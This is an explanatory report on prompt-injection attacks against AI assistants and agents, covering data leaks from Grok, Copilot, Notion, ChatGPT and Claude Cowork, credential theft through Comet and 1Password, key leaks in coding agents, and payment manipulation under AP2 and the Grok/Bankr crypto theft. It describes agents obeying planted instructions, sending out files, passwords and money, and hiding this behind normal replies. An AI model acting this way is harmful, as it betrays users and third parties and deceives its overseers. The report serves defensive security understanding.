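A chat history is usually easier to understand than the contents of a clipboard. Someone who asks an assistant about a blood test, for example, tends to write whose result it is, what the doctor said and why they are worried. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, Park's study for the security company Trend Micro, lists Social Security numbers, bank details, health records, business plans and passwords among the things attackers look for in conversations, uploaded documents and the assistant's memory.

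In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI showed that Grok, xAI's assistant, would send part of a conversation to an attacker if the user asked it to summarise a web page the attacker had prepared. Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the attack took "no click or warning".

Malwarebytes says the stolen material included the user's "conversation history", which could mean every chat the user has ever had with Grok. The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* reports that, in the demonstration, Grok sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and all the prompts the user had written in that conversation. By this account, the attacker did not get Grok's replies or the user's older chats.

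The user's side of a single conversation can still reveal a lot. If someone spends an hour asking Grok about a divorce and then asks it to summarise a page about custody law that an attacker wrote, the attacker could receive all the questions from that hour, along with the user's name and rough location. Without the name, the questions might be hard to connect to anyone.

Adversa says it told xAI about the flaw on 3 June 2026, directly and through the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa tried again on 4 and 10 August, and on 19 August, eleven weeks after the first report, the attack still worked. SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, did not respond when The Register asked for comment, so Adversa's account of the correspondence is the only public one. According to Malwarebytes,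 the researchers held back some details of the attack because xAI had not acted.

Malwarebytes advises people not to paste passwords, financial information or sensitive health details into AI chats unless they understand how the service will handle them. This would reduce the damage from a leak like Grok's but would not prevent one. A leak could still expose information the service has without the user typing it, such as their location or subscription tier. Many people also use an assistant largely because they can ask about their health or money.

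### Documents in connected accounts

AI assistants used at work often have access to far more than the conversation. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, files and messages the employee is allowed to open. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider use this access by sending the employee an email.

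The employee did not have to open the email or click on a link, which is why researchers call such attacks "zero-click". When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email as background material, follow the planted instruction in it and send out sensitive information from its context, which could include the employee's other mail or internal documents. The attack still depended on the employee asking a question that led Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email.

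Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said no customers had been attacked. EchoLeak therefore demonstrated what was possible, and Microsoft fixed the flaw before criminals were known to have found it.

Schneier's *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft* describes an attack on Notion's agent that became public in September 2025. The agent could read a company's workspace and search the web. The attacker put an instruction in a PDF, and the attack worked only if a user had the agent process that file. The agent then collected the names of the company's clients and the yearly subscription income from each, and sent them out through its web search.

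Web search can leak data because the search terms leave the user's control. A user might reasonably turn it on without considering this, since search looks like a way of bringing information in. Together with the private workspace and a stranger's PDF, it completed the lethal trifecta. Schneier mentions no response from Notion and stresses that the company is not unusual, since "everyone is rushing to deploy these systems".

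In August 2025, Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, presented AgentFlayer at the Black Hat security conference in the United States. AgentFlayer is a set of attacks on products from several makers, so it gives a better idea of how widespread the problem was than EchoLeak or the Notion attack.

eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* (2025) describes one that began when a user uploaded a document to ChatGPT for a summary. A planted instruction in the document made ChatGPT search the user's connected Google Drive for sensitive material, such as access keys, and send it to the attacker. The stolen material did not come from the document or from anything the user had said in the conversation. It was within reach only because the user had at some point connected a storage account, possibly for a quite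 different task.

Zenity's other demonstrations took different things:

- Agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio leaked entire databases of customer records.
- Salesforce's Einstein redirected a company's customer communications to an email address that the attacker controlled.
- Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked sensitive conversations after reading emails and calendar invitations from the attacker.
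- A further attack on ChatGPT, which started with an email, left false memories that could affect later sessions.

The Salesforce attack redirects a mailbox, so the attacker keeps receiving new messages until somebody notices, whereas a copied database is out of date from the day after the theft. AgentFlayer also included an attack on developers' credentials through the coding tool Cursor.

Zenity called all of this "zero-click", although in the ChatGPT case the user uploads the hostile file. The term seems to mean here that the user does nothing unusual, since Zenity described uploading such a file as "something we all do on a daily basis". This is a looser use than in EchoLeak, where the victim never had to handle the attacker's message. Careful users might avoid the ChatGPT attack by refusing a stranger's PDF, but they cannot stop a stranger from sending them an email.

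OpenAI and Microsoft issued patches after Zenity's report. According to the researchers, some other vendors, which eSecurity Planet doesn't name, declined and said their products were working as intended. Their position has some basis, because companies buy these agents to act on incoming documents and messages without supervision, and the customer decides what to connect. But a customer who lets an agent read support requests has not agreed to let anyone who files one copy the customer database.

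Zenity has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its chief technology officer spoke of "immediate, real-world consequences", but eSecurity Planet reported no victims. The patches are reasonable evidence that at least some of the flaws were real.

### Files on the user's own computer

A desktop agent can access documents that the user never uploaded to any service. Anthropic released its office agent, Claude Cowork, as a research preview in January 2026. Within two days, the security firm PromptArmor had documented a way to make it send out local files, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*.

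In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential documents and adds a file from the attacker. The file looks like a "skill", a document with instructions for Claude on how to do a particular job. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder using the skill. Cowork then sends the largest file it can find, in this case a credit estimate, to an account the attacker controls, without ever asking for approval.

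Delivering the attack through a skill makes it hard to defend against by training alone. People share skills online, and a skill, like the shared to-do list, is supposed to contain instructions, so the model cannot simply ignore them. The user chose to apply the skill to the folder only for analysis, and had not given the skill's author permission to receive the folder's contents.

PromptArmor first used Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model. In another test, an attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, which leaked customer records. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to limit damage, but this did not prevent the theft of the files.

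Anthropic already knew about the weakness because the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it in an earlier Claude product in October 2025. In Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged the flaw without fixing it and told users to "avoid granting access to local files with sensitive information".

This advice is hard to follow with an office agent. Work folders nearly always contain something confidential, and keeping all confidential files away from Cowork would remove much of the reason to use it. In *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026), Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace says that technically skilled people know how to isolate an agent and which connections to avoid, but most of the people Cowork is meant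 for do not.

After the report, Anthropic said it planned to update the virtual machine, according to Apostol on 16 January. The update would reduce Cowork's access to sensitive folders and change how the virtual machine works with the service through which the files had left. Like other restrictions on an outgoing channel, the update could work even when the model has obeyed the attacker.

The models have also improved considerably since January. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in one of the company's evaluations succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Cowork, even without additional detectors. The result covers one set of attacks, which Anthropic first developed for the pilot of its browser extension, and it mainly measures whether the models can be fooled, not what would happen to the files if one were.

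A user may not be able to tell afterwards that an agent has stolen a file. Park tested Pandora, a research agent that Trend Micro built with unrestricted internet access and the ability to run any code. A Word document that looked like an actor's CV led Pandora to send sensitive data to an outside server and then reply "Task complete", as the attacker had dictated. Researchers call this concealment, meaning that the agent's final answer gives no sign that it followed a planted instruction. The test suggests that a normal-looking answer does little to rule out theft. It is weak evidence of how often such thefts would succeed, because Pandora lacked the safeguards of a commercial product and the user request was specially written.

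### A forged click with no planted text

In July 2026 Manifold Security disclosed a flaw in the browser extension Claude for Chrome that could expose similar material without any planted instruction. Manifold found that another extension with permission to act on Anthropic's claude.ai site could imitate a user's click there and start one of nine ready-made tasks.

According to The Hacker News (2026), three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, their most recent Google document with its comments, and their calendar. The rogue extension might have had no permission to open any of these itself, but it could use Claude's access by starting Claude.

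The error in this case was in the extension's software, which did not check whether a person had really clicked. The model made no mistake in carrying out the prompt, which Anthropic had written, and the attack worked the same way with Opus, Sonnet and Fable. Manifold classified the attack as indirect prompt injection, which stretches the term because the attacker contributes no text for the model to read. "Confused deputy", which the security firm LayerX had used for an earlier flaw in the same product, fits better.

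In that earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, a rogue extension could send Claude any text. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to the nine tasks. This was an improvement because attackers could no longer write the agent's instructions, but they could still choose when the agent acted and which of the user's accounts it read.

The severity of this flaw depends mostly on whether the user has switched on "Act without asking". By default, Claude for Chrome asks the user to confirm an action before taking it. A forged task then produces an approval box, and a user who hasn't asked for anything has a fair chance of finding it strange. With "Act without asking" on, the task runs without confirmation. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other.

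The Hacker News describes how the forged click gets Claude to read the mail, but not how the mail would reach the attacker. It therefore doesn't show a complete theft, as the Grok and Cowork demonstrations did. The attack also requires the victim to have a malicious or hijacked extension installed, which is harder to arrange than sending an email.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day and then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". By 9 June, Anthropic had marked that internal report as resolved. The Hacker News examined the version released on 7 July and found that it still had the flaw. As of 14 July, Anthropic had neither released a patch nor responded publicly. It may have been preparing a fix or may have decided that the remaining risk did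 not justify one.

In *ThisBash Escape*, published in November 2026 by the company Forever Security, Weizman found that a rogue browser extension could use Claude Dispatch to run code on the user's computer. Dispatch passes work from a phone or browser to Claude's desktop application. The code could also run on another computer signed into the same account, so an extension on someone's home browser might reach their work laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that the underlying problem remains because other Claude features also let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine.

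### Comparing the losses

The products differ more in how well an attacker can choose what to take than in how sensitive their data is. Grok leaked whatever the user had typed in that conversation, whether or not it was sensitive. Cowork sent the largest file in the folder, which is not always a valuable one. The attack on Notion's agent targeted the client list, and ChatGPT searched a whole Google Drive for secrets on the attacker's behalf. An agent that can search can find the valuable documents for the attacker, so connecting it to a broad collection of mostly dull documents can be more dangerous than it looks.

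The user isn't always the main victim. Neither the companies on the client list in the Notion attack nor the people whose records the Copilot Studio agents leaked had chosen to use those agents.

The access keys in the Google Drive case would give an attacker the most further access, followed by any private mail that includes password-reset messages. The prompts stolen from Grok would give none unless the user had typed in a password, though a fraudster could use them to write a very persuasive email. Weizman's finding differs from all of these because an attacker who can run code on a computer may no longer need the agent.

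Users can completely undo only one of these harms, the overwritten clipboard, by copying something else before pasting. A company can stop a redirected mailbox and delete a false memory once it finds them, but it cannot recover messages that have already leaked. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak protected every customer at once, but if someone had used the flaw earlier, the fix would not have retrieved any stolen documents. What a person told a chatbot about their health or marriage may stay sensitive for the rest of their life, while a client list slowly loses its value as prices and contracts change.

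## Theft of passwords, keys and login codes

An attacker who steals a password can keep collecting new documents and messages for as long as the password works, without needing the agent again, whereas a stolen document gives them only what it contains. Researchers have made agents from Perplexity, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft give up login codes, saved passwords or access keys.

### Misusing a session and stealing a credential

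An attacker misuses the user's session when a planted instruction makes an agent open private messages or change a setting in an account where the user is logged in. The attacker can do only what the agent can do, and only while the agent is working in the account. They lose this access when the user logs out, but they keep whatever the agent has already sent them.

An attacker who steals a credential can use it without the agent. With the user's password, for example, they can try to log in from another computer a week later, when the agent isn't running. Making the agent safer after the theft will not shut them out.

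How long this access lasts depends on the credential. A login code usually expires within minutes, a password works until its owner changes it, and an access key for a cloud service may work until somebody cancels it. Programs use these keys with no person present, so the service often doesn't require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A key can therefore be more useful to a thief than the password of the programmer who created it.

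An attacker can also use an agent's logged-in session to get a credential. The agent may be able to display a saved password, request a login code or set a new password. Most of the demonstrations against browser agents worked this way.

### Where agents come across credentials

Password managers store a person's logins in one encrypted vault and fill them in on websites. AI agents often have to log in to websites to complete tasks, so the makers of AI browsers have good reason to connect them to password managers. In September 2025, 1Password released an extension of its password manager for Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, and promised that "credentials stay private, even when engaging with AI features".

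Email accounts contain credentials because many services send login codes and password-reset links by email. People also email passwords to colleagues or to themselves and forget to delete the messages. An agent that can search the inbox for a flight booking can also find these credentials.

The access keys that coding agents come across are often in configuration files or environment variables (named settings a program receives when it starts). Keys can also end up in a code repository, the shared store of a project's files, where everyone with access can read them.

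### A login code from Gmail

Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at the browser company Brave, found in July 2025 that a stranger's comment on Reddit could make Comet give away a login code. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a demonstration in which a user who was logged in to Gmail asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page. The agent obtained the user's email address, read a new login code for their Perplexity account in Gmail, and posted both as a reply on Reddit, where the attacker could read them. The address and code were enough to take over the Perplexity account.

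Browsers have long stopped one site from reading what a person has open on another, so a Reddit page cannot normally read that person's Gmail. Comet's agent got around this protection because it could read both sites while logged in as the user. Chaikin and Sahib question why a browser should be able to open someone's email when its only task is to summarise a discussion.

The attacker would have had to use the code before it expired, and other Reddit readers could have seen it too. Brave's researchers took over only the Perplexity account, not the mailbox. But the agent could read the whole inbox, so an attacker might have made it search for codes from other services.

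Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and released a fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be closed, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further tests showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. Brave was developing a competing agent, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison, but Perplexity's acknowledgement supports the finding. Brave later disclosed similar problems in other products. OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas, according to Sahib's *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*.

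### An unlocked password manager

In March 2026 Zenity (2026) announced PleaseFix, a group of flaws in AI browsers, including one that let an attacker get into a user's 1Password vault through Comet. The attacker sends a calendar invitation containing a planted instruction. The user, whose 1Password extension is unlocked, asks Comet to handle the invitation. Zenity called the attack "zero-click", in the same loose sense as for AgentFlayer.

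Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes two attacks on the Comet agent. In one, the agent opened the 1Password vault, read a saved username and password, and sent them to the researchers' server. In the other, it took over the account by changing the password and sending out the Secret Key, a long code that 1Password requires along with the password when someone signs in on a new device. Both times, Comet's final answer suggested that it had only handled the invitation.

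The Secret Key normally prevents a thief who has only someone's 1Password password from opening the vault on another computer. But the agent was already inside the vault on the user's own computer, where an owner can look up the key. When the agent went to change the password, the extension filled in the old one. In the configuration that Zenity Labs tested, the extension could stay unlocked for eight hours and signed the browser in to 1Password's website automatically.

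The theft of a single login is hard to notice but limited in size. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, note that the extension gives access to only one item at a time and cannot export a whole vault. An attacker who takes over the account, however, can open the vault on their own machine and read everything in it. The owner is more likely to notice a takeover because their old password stops working, but by then the attacker may have copied the contents.

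Multi-factor authentication, which requires an additional proof of identity at login, would have kept the attacker from signing in after the takeover. A company that manages its employees' logins centrally could have blocked the password change by requiring an administrator's approval. Neither measure would have stopped the agent from reading out saved passwords, because it did so in a session the user had already opened.

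Zenity Labs reported the problem to both companies on 3 November 2025. 1Password replied the next day and concluded three weeks later that its product had no vulnerability. Hall and Sen call the problem an "ecosystem-level risk" and say that nothing bypassed 1Password's security controls. They are right that nothing bypassed the controls, because the extension gave a signed-in browser the access it was designed to give. But that design made more sense when the user was probably responsible for anything that happened in the browser. 1Password had also promoted its extension specifically for use in an AI browser, so it could have foreseen that an agent would act there.

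In January 2026, 1Password added a setting that turns off automatic sign-in to its website. It also has a setting that makes it ask the user before filling in a login. Zenity Labs says the two settings together would have made the attack impossible. Both were off by default.

Perplexity acknowledged the report on 4 December. By 13 February it had improved its detection of such attacks, tightened the agent's confirmation requirements and let users block the agent from specific sites. Zenity Labs considers the site block the strongest measure because it works even if the model is following the attacker's instruction. But users must list the sites themselves, and those unaware of this attack are unlikely to include their password manager.

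Zenity credits Perplexity with fixing the underlying problem before the announcement, but the evidence is less conclusive than that suggests. PleaseFix also included an attack that stole files from the user's computer. Perplexity responded by blocking the agent's access to local files, but Zenity says it later got past this block twice.

### Access keys in automated code review

Security engineer Aonan Guan found that text submitted by an outsider could make coding agents reveal the secrets of the project they were working on. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him test the attack on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

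These agents ran in GitHub Actions, a service that can start automated jobs when someone, possibly a stranger if the project is public, proposes a change or reports a bug. That person's text enters the agent's context, and the job may hold the project's keys. In the demonstration against Anthropic's tool, environment variables containing secrets appeared in the job's log, which Guan remarks nobody checks, "but an attacker would".

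According to Guan's account, reposted by ThreatCluster, Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid him $100. It blocked one command that the agent could use to find secrets, but that does not remove the keys from the agent's reach. It also added security advice to the documentation and said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That is a problem for a security reviewer, because checking strangers' code is an obvious use for one, though it may be acceptable for a private project whose contributors all know each other.

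Google and GitHub also paid rewards. VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or gave the flaw a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Security teams use that catalogue to see which of their tools need attention, so a company that had installed one of these agents might never have learned that it should replace its keys.

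### Six browser agents and a repository

Programmers are also at risk when they use an ordinary browser agent while logged in to GitHub. In June 2026 LayerX published a test of five AI browsers (ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and Anthropic's extension for Chrome. A user asked each agent to solve a puzzle game on a web page. The page led the agent to the user's work repository, where the agent copied login details for SSH, a common way to log in to remote computers, and gave them to the attacker. All six agents did this without objecting.

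LayerX says the agents treated the game as a fictional world where their usual safety rules did not apply. The user's request probably mattered too, because someone who asks an agent to play a game wants it to follow the game's rules. The agents' mistake was to let the game's author decide what they could do in the user's other accounts. LayerX also says that winning a game does not justify opening a private repository.

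*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the "credentials" were in a harmless test file. LayerX doesn't report how many times it tested each product, so the result shows that all six could fail but not how often they would.

LayerX had reported the problem to the makers between October 2025 and January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed its browser, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied. Mascellino asked the companies for comment, but the article contains no replies from them.

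### Passwords and codes in Copilot's reach

Microsoft's Copilot assistants can expose credentials that people have left in their email. In August 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a flaw it named CoSnitch. The victim only had to click a link for Copilot to send private data to the attacker. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports that the data included a password from the victim's inbox.

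According to Ars Technica's *Microsoft Copilot reveals secret input that allowed it to be hacked*, the researchers found the flaw by asking Copilot about its own workings. Its answers revealed the undocumented input that made the attack possible. An attacker could have asked the same questions, so keeping the input secret gave Microsoft little protection.

The accounts disagree about which Copilot was vulnerable. Ars Technica says it was Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, the business product. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) names Copilot Personal, the consumer version, but also says the attack took data "from enterprises". This matters because a business assistant can often search a company's documents as well as one person's mail. Varonis is the better authority on what it tested, so the case is weak evidence about the business product. Microsoft released a patch on 18 August, about eight months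 after Varonis reported the flaw.

SearchLeak, another one-click flaw that Varonis described in June, provides clearer evidence about the business version. Taler (2026) says in *SearchLeak* that an attacker could use it to steal email, meeting details and two-factor login codes. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw and scored its severity at 6.5 out of 10, or medium, because the victim had to click. Varonis called it critical. Needing a click makes an attack less certain to succeed, but email fraudsters routinely persuade people to click on links.

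Some attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot don't require the victim to click anything. In December 2026 Cato AI Labs published three, under the name ReLeak, in which the attacker only had to send the victim an email. As with EchoLeak in 2025, the data leaked when the victim later made an ordinary request and Copilot retrieved that email. The attacks exposed private work data in general, which in many inboxes would include passwords and codes. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) says that one documented safeguard failed, because Copilot's isolated environment for running code didn't block outgoing traffic.

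According to AIAIAI.FYI, the ReLeak researchers knew of no real attacks, and Microsoft had fixed all three flaws by 15 November. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) could suggest that criminals were using ReLeak, because it describes a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims".

### How one login opens others

An attacker who controls a mailbox can use password-reset emails to get into its owner's other accounts. For example, old receipts may show where the owner shops. The attacker can then reset the password at one of those shops and perhaps do the same at other services, including ones that can move money.

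An attacker who steals a password vault doesn't need to reset any passwords, because the vault already contains the victim's other logins. A stolen access key can also give access to other systems. If it opens a private repository, the attacker gets the code, which may contain keys to a database or a cloud account. Whoever left those keys in the code probably assumed that only colleagues would read it.

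A second proof of identity can break this chain if the attacker cannot reach its source. A code sent by email adds no protection once the attacker, or an agent under the attacker's influence, can read the mailbox. A code from a phone app is better, but many people store these codes in the same password manager vault as their passwords for convenience, and 1Password's extension for Comet can fill in both.

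The victim has to secure the mailbox before changing the shop password, because an attacker who still controls the mailbox can reset that password again. After a vault takeover, the victim needs to replace every login that was in the vault, starting with those that give access to other accounts.

### A leak with no attacker

An agent can also leak credentials when nobody has attacked it. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports on a coding agent that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files because it kept no memory of earlier warnings. The leaked secrets also included access tokens for human resources software.

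This agent exposed much the same kind of material as the coding agents in Guan's research, and for a similar reason. It could access secrets, most of which it did not need for its task. Prompt injection is therefore not the only reason to keep keys away from agents.

Prompt injection lets an attacker decide what to steal and where to send it. A password that an agent accidentally copies into a log may stay there unnoticed until the owner replaces it, but in the PleaseFix demonstration, the login went straight to a server that the researchers controlled. An attacker can also choose the most valuable account and try the same text on many people, whereas an accidental leak exposes whatever the agent happens to read.

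An accidental leak may also be easier to discover. The coding agent disclosed its leak, while Comet gave its user a normal answer after handing over the vault. But an accidental leak can do as much damage as an attack if a criminal finds the password before its owner changes it.

Keeping secrets out of the model's context helps in both situations. For example, 1Password now lets Claude sign in to websites without seeing the password, once the user has approved the request. The agent has no password to leak, but it is still logged in to the account, and a planted instruction can make it misuse the session.

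## Unauthorised payments and bank transfers

If the logged-in account is at a bank or a shop, an attacker who misdirects the agent may be able to take money. The amount depends on what checks come between the agent's decision and the payment, and on whether anyone can reverse the payment.

### Four ways an agent can pay

The most direct route is the bank's own website, where a browser agent in a logged-in session can fill in the transfer form as the customer would. Many banks then ask for another approval, such as a code or a tap in a phone app, especially when the recipient is new or the sum is large. Their fraud systems may also hold an unusual transfer. Phone approval leaves the decision with the customer, as long as they read the recipient's name and the amount first.

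Bank transfers are hard to reverse. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* classifies real-time transfers, such as those made through Brazil's Pix and India's UPI, as "push" payments, in which the payer sends the money. The payer's bank generally has to ask the recipient's bank to return it, and by then a fraudster may have moved it. Some countries require banks to reimburse defrauded customers, but the fraudster may still have the money.

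An agent can also pay with a card that a shop has on file just by placing an order. The card issuer decides whether to approve the charge. It may first ask the cardholder to confirm the payment through 3-D Secure, a system for checking online card payments, but many purchases with a stored card go through without this step.

Card payments are usually easier to undo. The shop can cancel the order or give a refund, and the cardholder can dispute the charge with the card issuer, which may take the money back from the shop. A dispute is less likely to succeed when the agent has bought a real product from a legitimate shop through the user's own account. If the user wanted a kettle and the agent bought an overpriced one, the shop has a valid order and the user has a kettle, so the user can complain only about the price.

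Some companies have built payment systems specifically for agents. These record what the user authorised so that the shop and the payment companies can check it. They usually work on top of an existing payment method, which largely determines whether anyone can reverse the payment.

A cryptocurrency wallet may have no such company to ask. Software that controls the wallet's secret key signs a transfer and sends it to the network. Limits on the amount or the recipient apply only if somebody has set them. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), recovering the money then depends on the other party, public pressure or the police.

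### Signed payment mandates

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is meant to let a shop check that an agent has permission to make a purchase. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026, the same month Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards.

It does this with mandates, digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. The signature lets a recipient check who approved the record and whether anyone has changed it since. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the money what the agent may pay.

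If the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs the checkout. The user sees the items and the price on a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, which a language model must not operate. When the user approves, both mandates include a hash of the merchant's checkout, a short code calculated from its contents. If someone changes the checkout or tries to use the payment for a different one, the hashes no longer match, and the payment companies or the merchant should refuse the transaction.

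Users can also authorise a purchase in advance, for example by telling the agent to buy shoes when the price drops below $100. They approve limits, and the agent later signs for a particular purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase is within the limits. In one example from the documentation, the user lets the agent spend up to $200 at approved merchants within an hour. A payment of $199 to one of those merchants passes the check.

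Ordinary software must make these checks, so that a planted instruction cannot override them. AP2 assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It accepts that a manipulated agent may choose a bad product, and relies on the limits to cap the loss.

The cap's protection depends on the limits the user approves. The agent drafts them, and a user in a hurry may accept whatever it proposes. If someone who wants a $40 kettle authorises up to $500 for "a kitchen appliance", an attacker could get the agent to spend up to $500 on a different appliance.

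Mandates also provide evidence if the user later disputes a purchase. The evidence may not help a user whose agent was manipulated, because the records will show a valid approval. AP2 leaves others to decide how to settle the dispute.

### What mandates do and do not protect

Signatures protect a purchase from changes made after the user or agent has signed, but they do not show why the agent chose it. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight of them high in at least one arrangement of agents and tools. They demonstrated all eight on a system they built, because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available. They found that a purchase could have valid signatures and still not be what the user wanted.

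Their ratings depend heavily on how much importance they give to risks specific to agents. They average a conventional severity score with a score for agent-related factors, such as autonomy and unpredictability, then multiply by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations. For planted text that influences the agent before anyone signs, this gives

$$\frac{8.3 + 6.5}{2} \times 0.97 \approx 7.2$$

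For reusing a valid mandate in a system with one shopping agent, it gives

$$\frac{8.9 + 4.0}{2} \times 0.97 \approx 6.3$$

The high band starts at 7.0, so reusing a mandate is only a medium threat by this measure, although it has the higher conventional score of the two. A bank that cares mainly about the size of a possible loss might reasonably reverse the ranking.

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, had already tested an agent built on the earlier version of AP2. They asked it to find basketball shoes and planted an instruction in one product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly conflicted with what the user had asked for. Without the instruction, it made no such errors in ten trials. The user would still have had to approve the purchase before any money was paid.

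In September, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, published a larger test using the sample software for version 0.2. A dishonest merchant controlled only the text of its product listings. The researchers used this text to attack three different parts of a purchase:

- **Looking up a payment method.** The agent retrieved another customer's payment details in 90% of 50 trials. These details were a label, such as the card brand and last four digits, so the attacker could not spend money with them.
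- **Filling the cart.** In 56% of 50 trials, the signed cart did not match the listing. For example, it might contain an extra item or a higher price.
- **Choosing a product.** A false claim about the products, such as one about availability, led the agent to recommend a more expensive item in 73.3% of 90 trials.

A mandate cannot prevent the payment-method leak because the agent looks up the card before there is a cart to approve. The protection has to come from the wallet service, which should not give one customer's details to another customer's agent.

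A false claim about a product, such as a shop saying that the cheaper model is no longer available, is harder to deal with. It contains no command, and the item is on sale at the advertised price, so every signature and every line of the cart is correct. A human shopper might also believe the claim, but an agent may act on it without telling the user that a cheaper model was listed.

These percentages are probably close to a worst case for the models involved. The researchers used small Google models and reworded the attacks over several rounds, which raised the success rate of the payment-method attack from 32% to 90%. The product-choice figure comes from a newer model than the other two figures. On the older model, the false claims worked only 23.3% of the time. They worked on Claude Opus 5 in 1.2% of trials, and the model sometimes offered to check the claim with the merchant. No real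 shoppers took part, so the results do not show how many people would notice an altered cart before approving it.

The sample agent for purchases with the user present set no limits in its mandates, so Louck and colleagues checked what would have happened if it had. They applied AP2's list of approved payees and its spending cap to manipulated purchases from tests on 27 models.

| What the attack changed | Purchases | Effect of the limits |
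|---|---:|---|
| Who received the payment | 634 | The payee list blocked all of them |
| The price of the requested item | 534 | A cap at the original price blocked all of them |
| The contents of the cart, by adding an item within the displayed total | 597 | The cap blocked none of them |
| The choice of product, in favour of a more expensive one | 567 | A tight cap blocked all of them, but a generous one did not |

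The limits work well against an attacker who redirects a payment or inflates a bill, but are much weaker against an approved merchant who sells the user something unnecessary for less than the cap. Even then they help a good deal, because they reduce the possible loss from the account balance to the price of a bad purchase.

The researchers propose comparing the signed cart with the original listing, which would catch the added items. To catch an agent manipulated into choosing a more expensive product, they would have the user confirm any purchase that costs more than the cheapest suitable one. This rule flagged all 68 successful manipulations they tried it on. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of premium products, all of them when the user had not stated a budget.

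Google accepted the payment-method leak as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to it, but the attack still worked when the researchers published. Google was still reviewing their findings on product choice.

### The Grok and Bankr transfer

In May 2026, an attacker took cryptocurrency worth at least $150,000 by using Grok, an AI system that answers people publicly on the social network X, to send instructions to Bankr's AI bot. Bankr is a service that lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing to it in ordinary language.

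Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one. Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said nobody at xAI administered this wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's explanation that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet".

On 4 May, the attacker posted a message that led Grok to publish a transfer order addressed to Bankr's bot. The bot treated Grok's reply as an instruction from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion tokens of a cryptocurrency called DRB to the attacker, who quickly moved them to another wallet and sold them. The attacker did not need the wallet's secret key or Grok's password.

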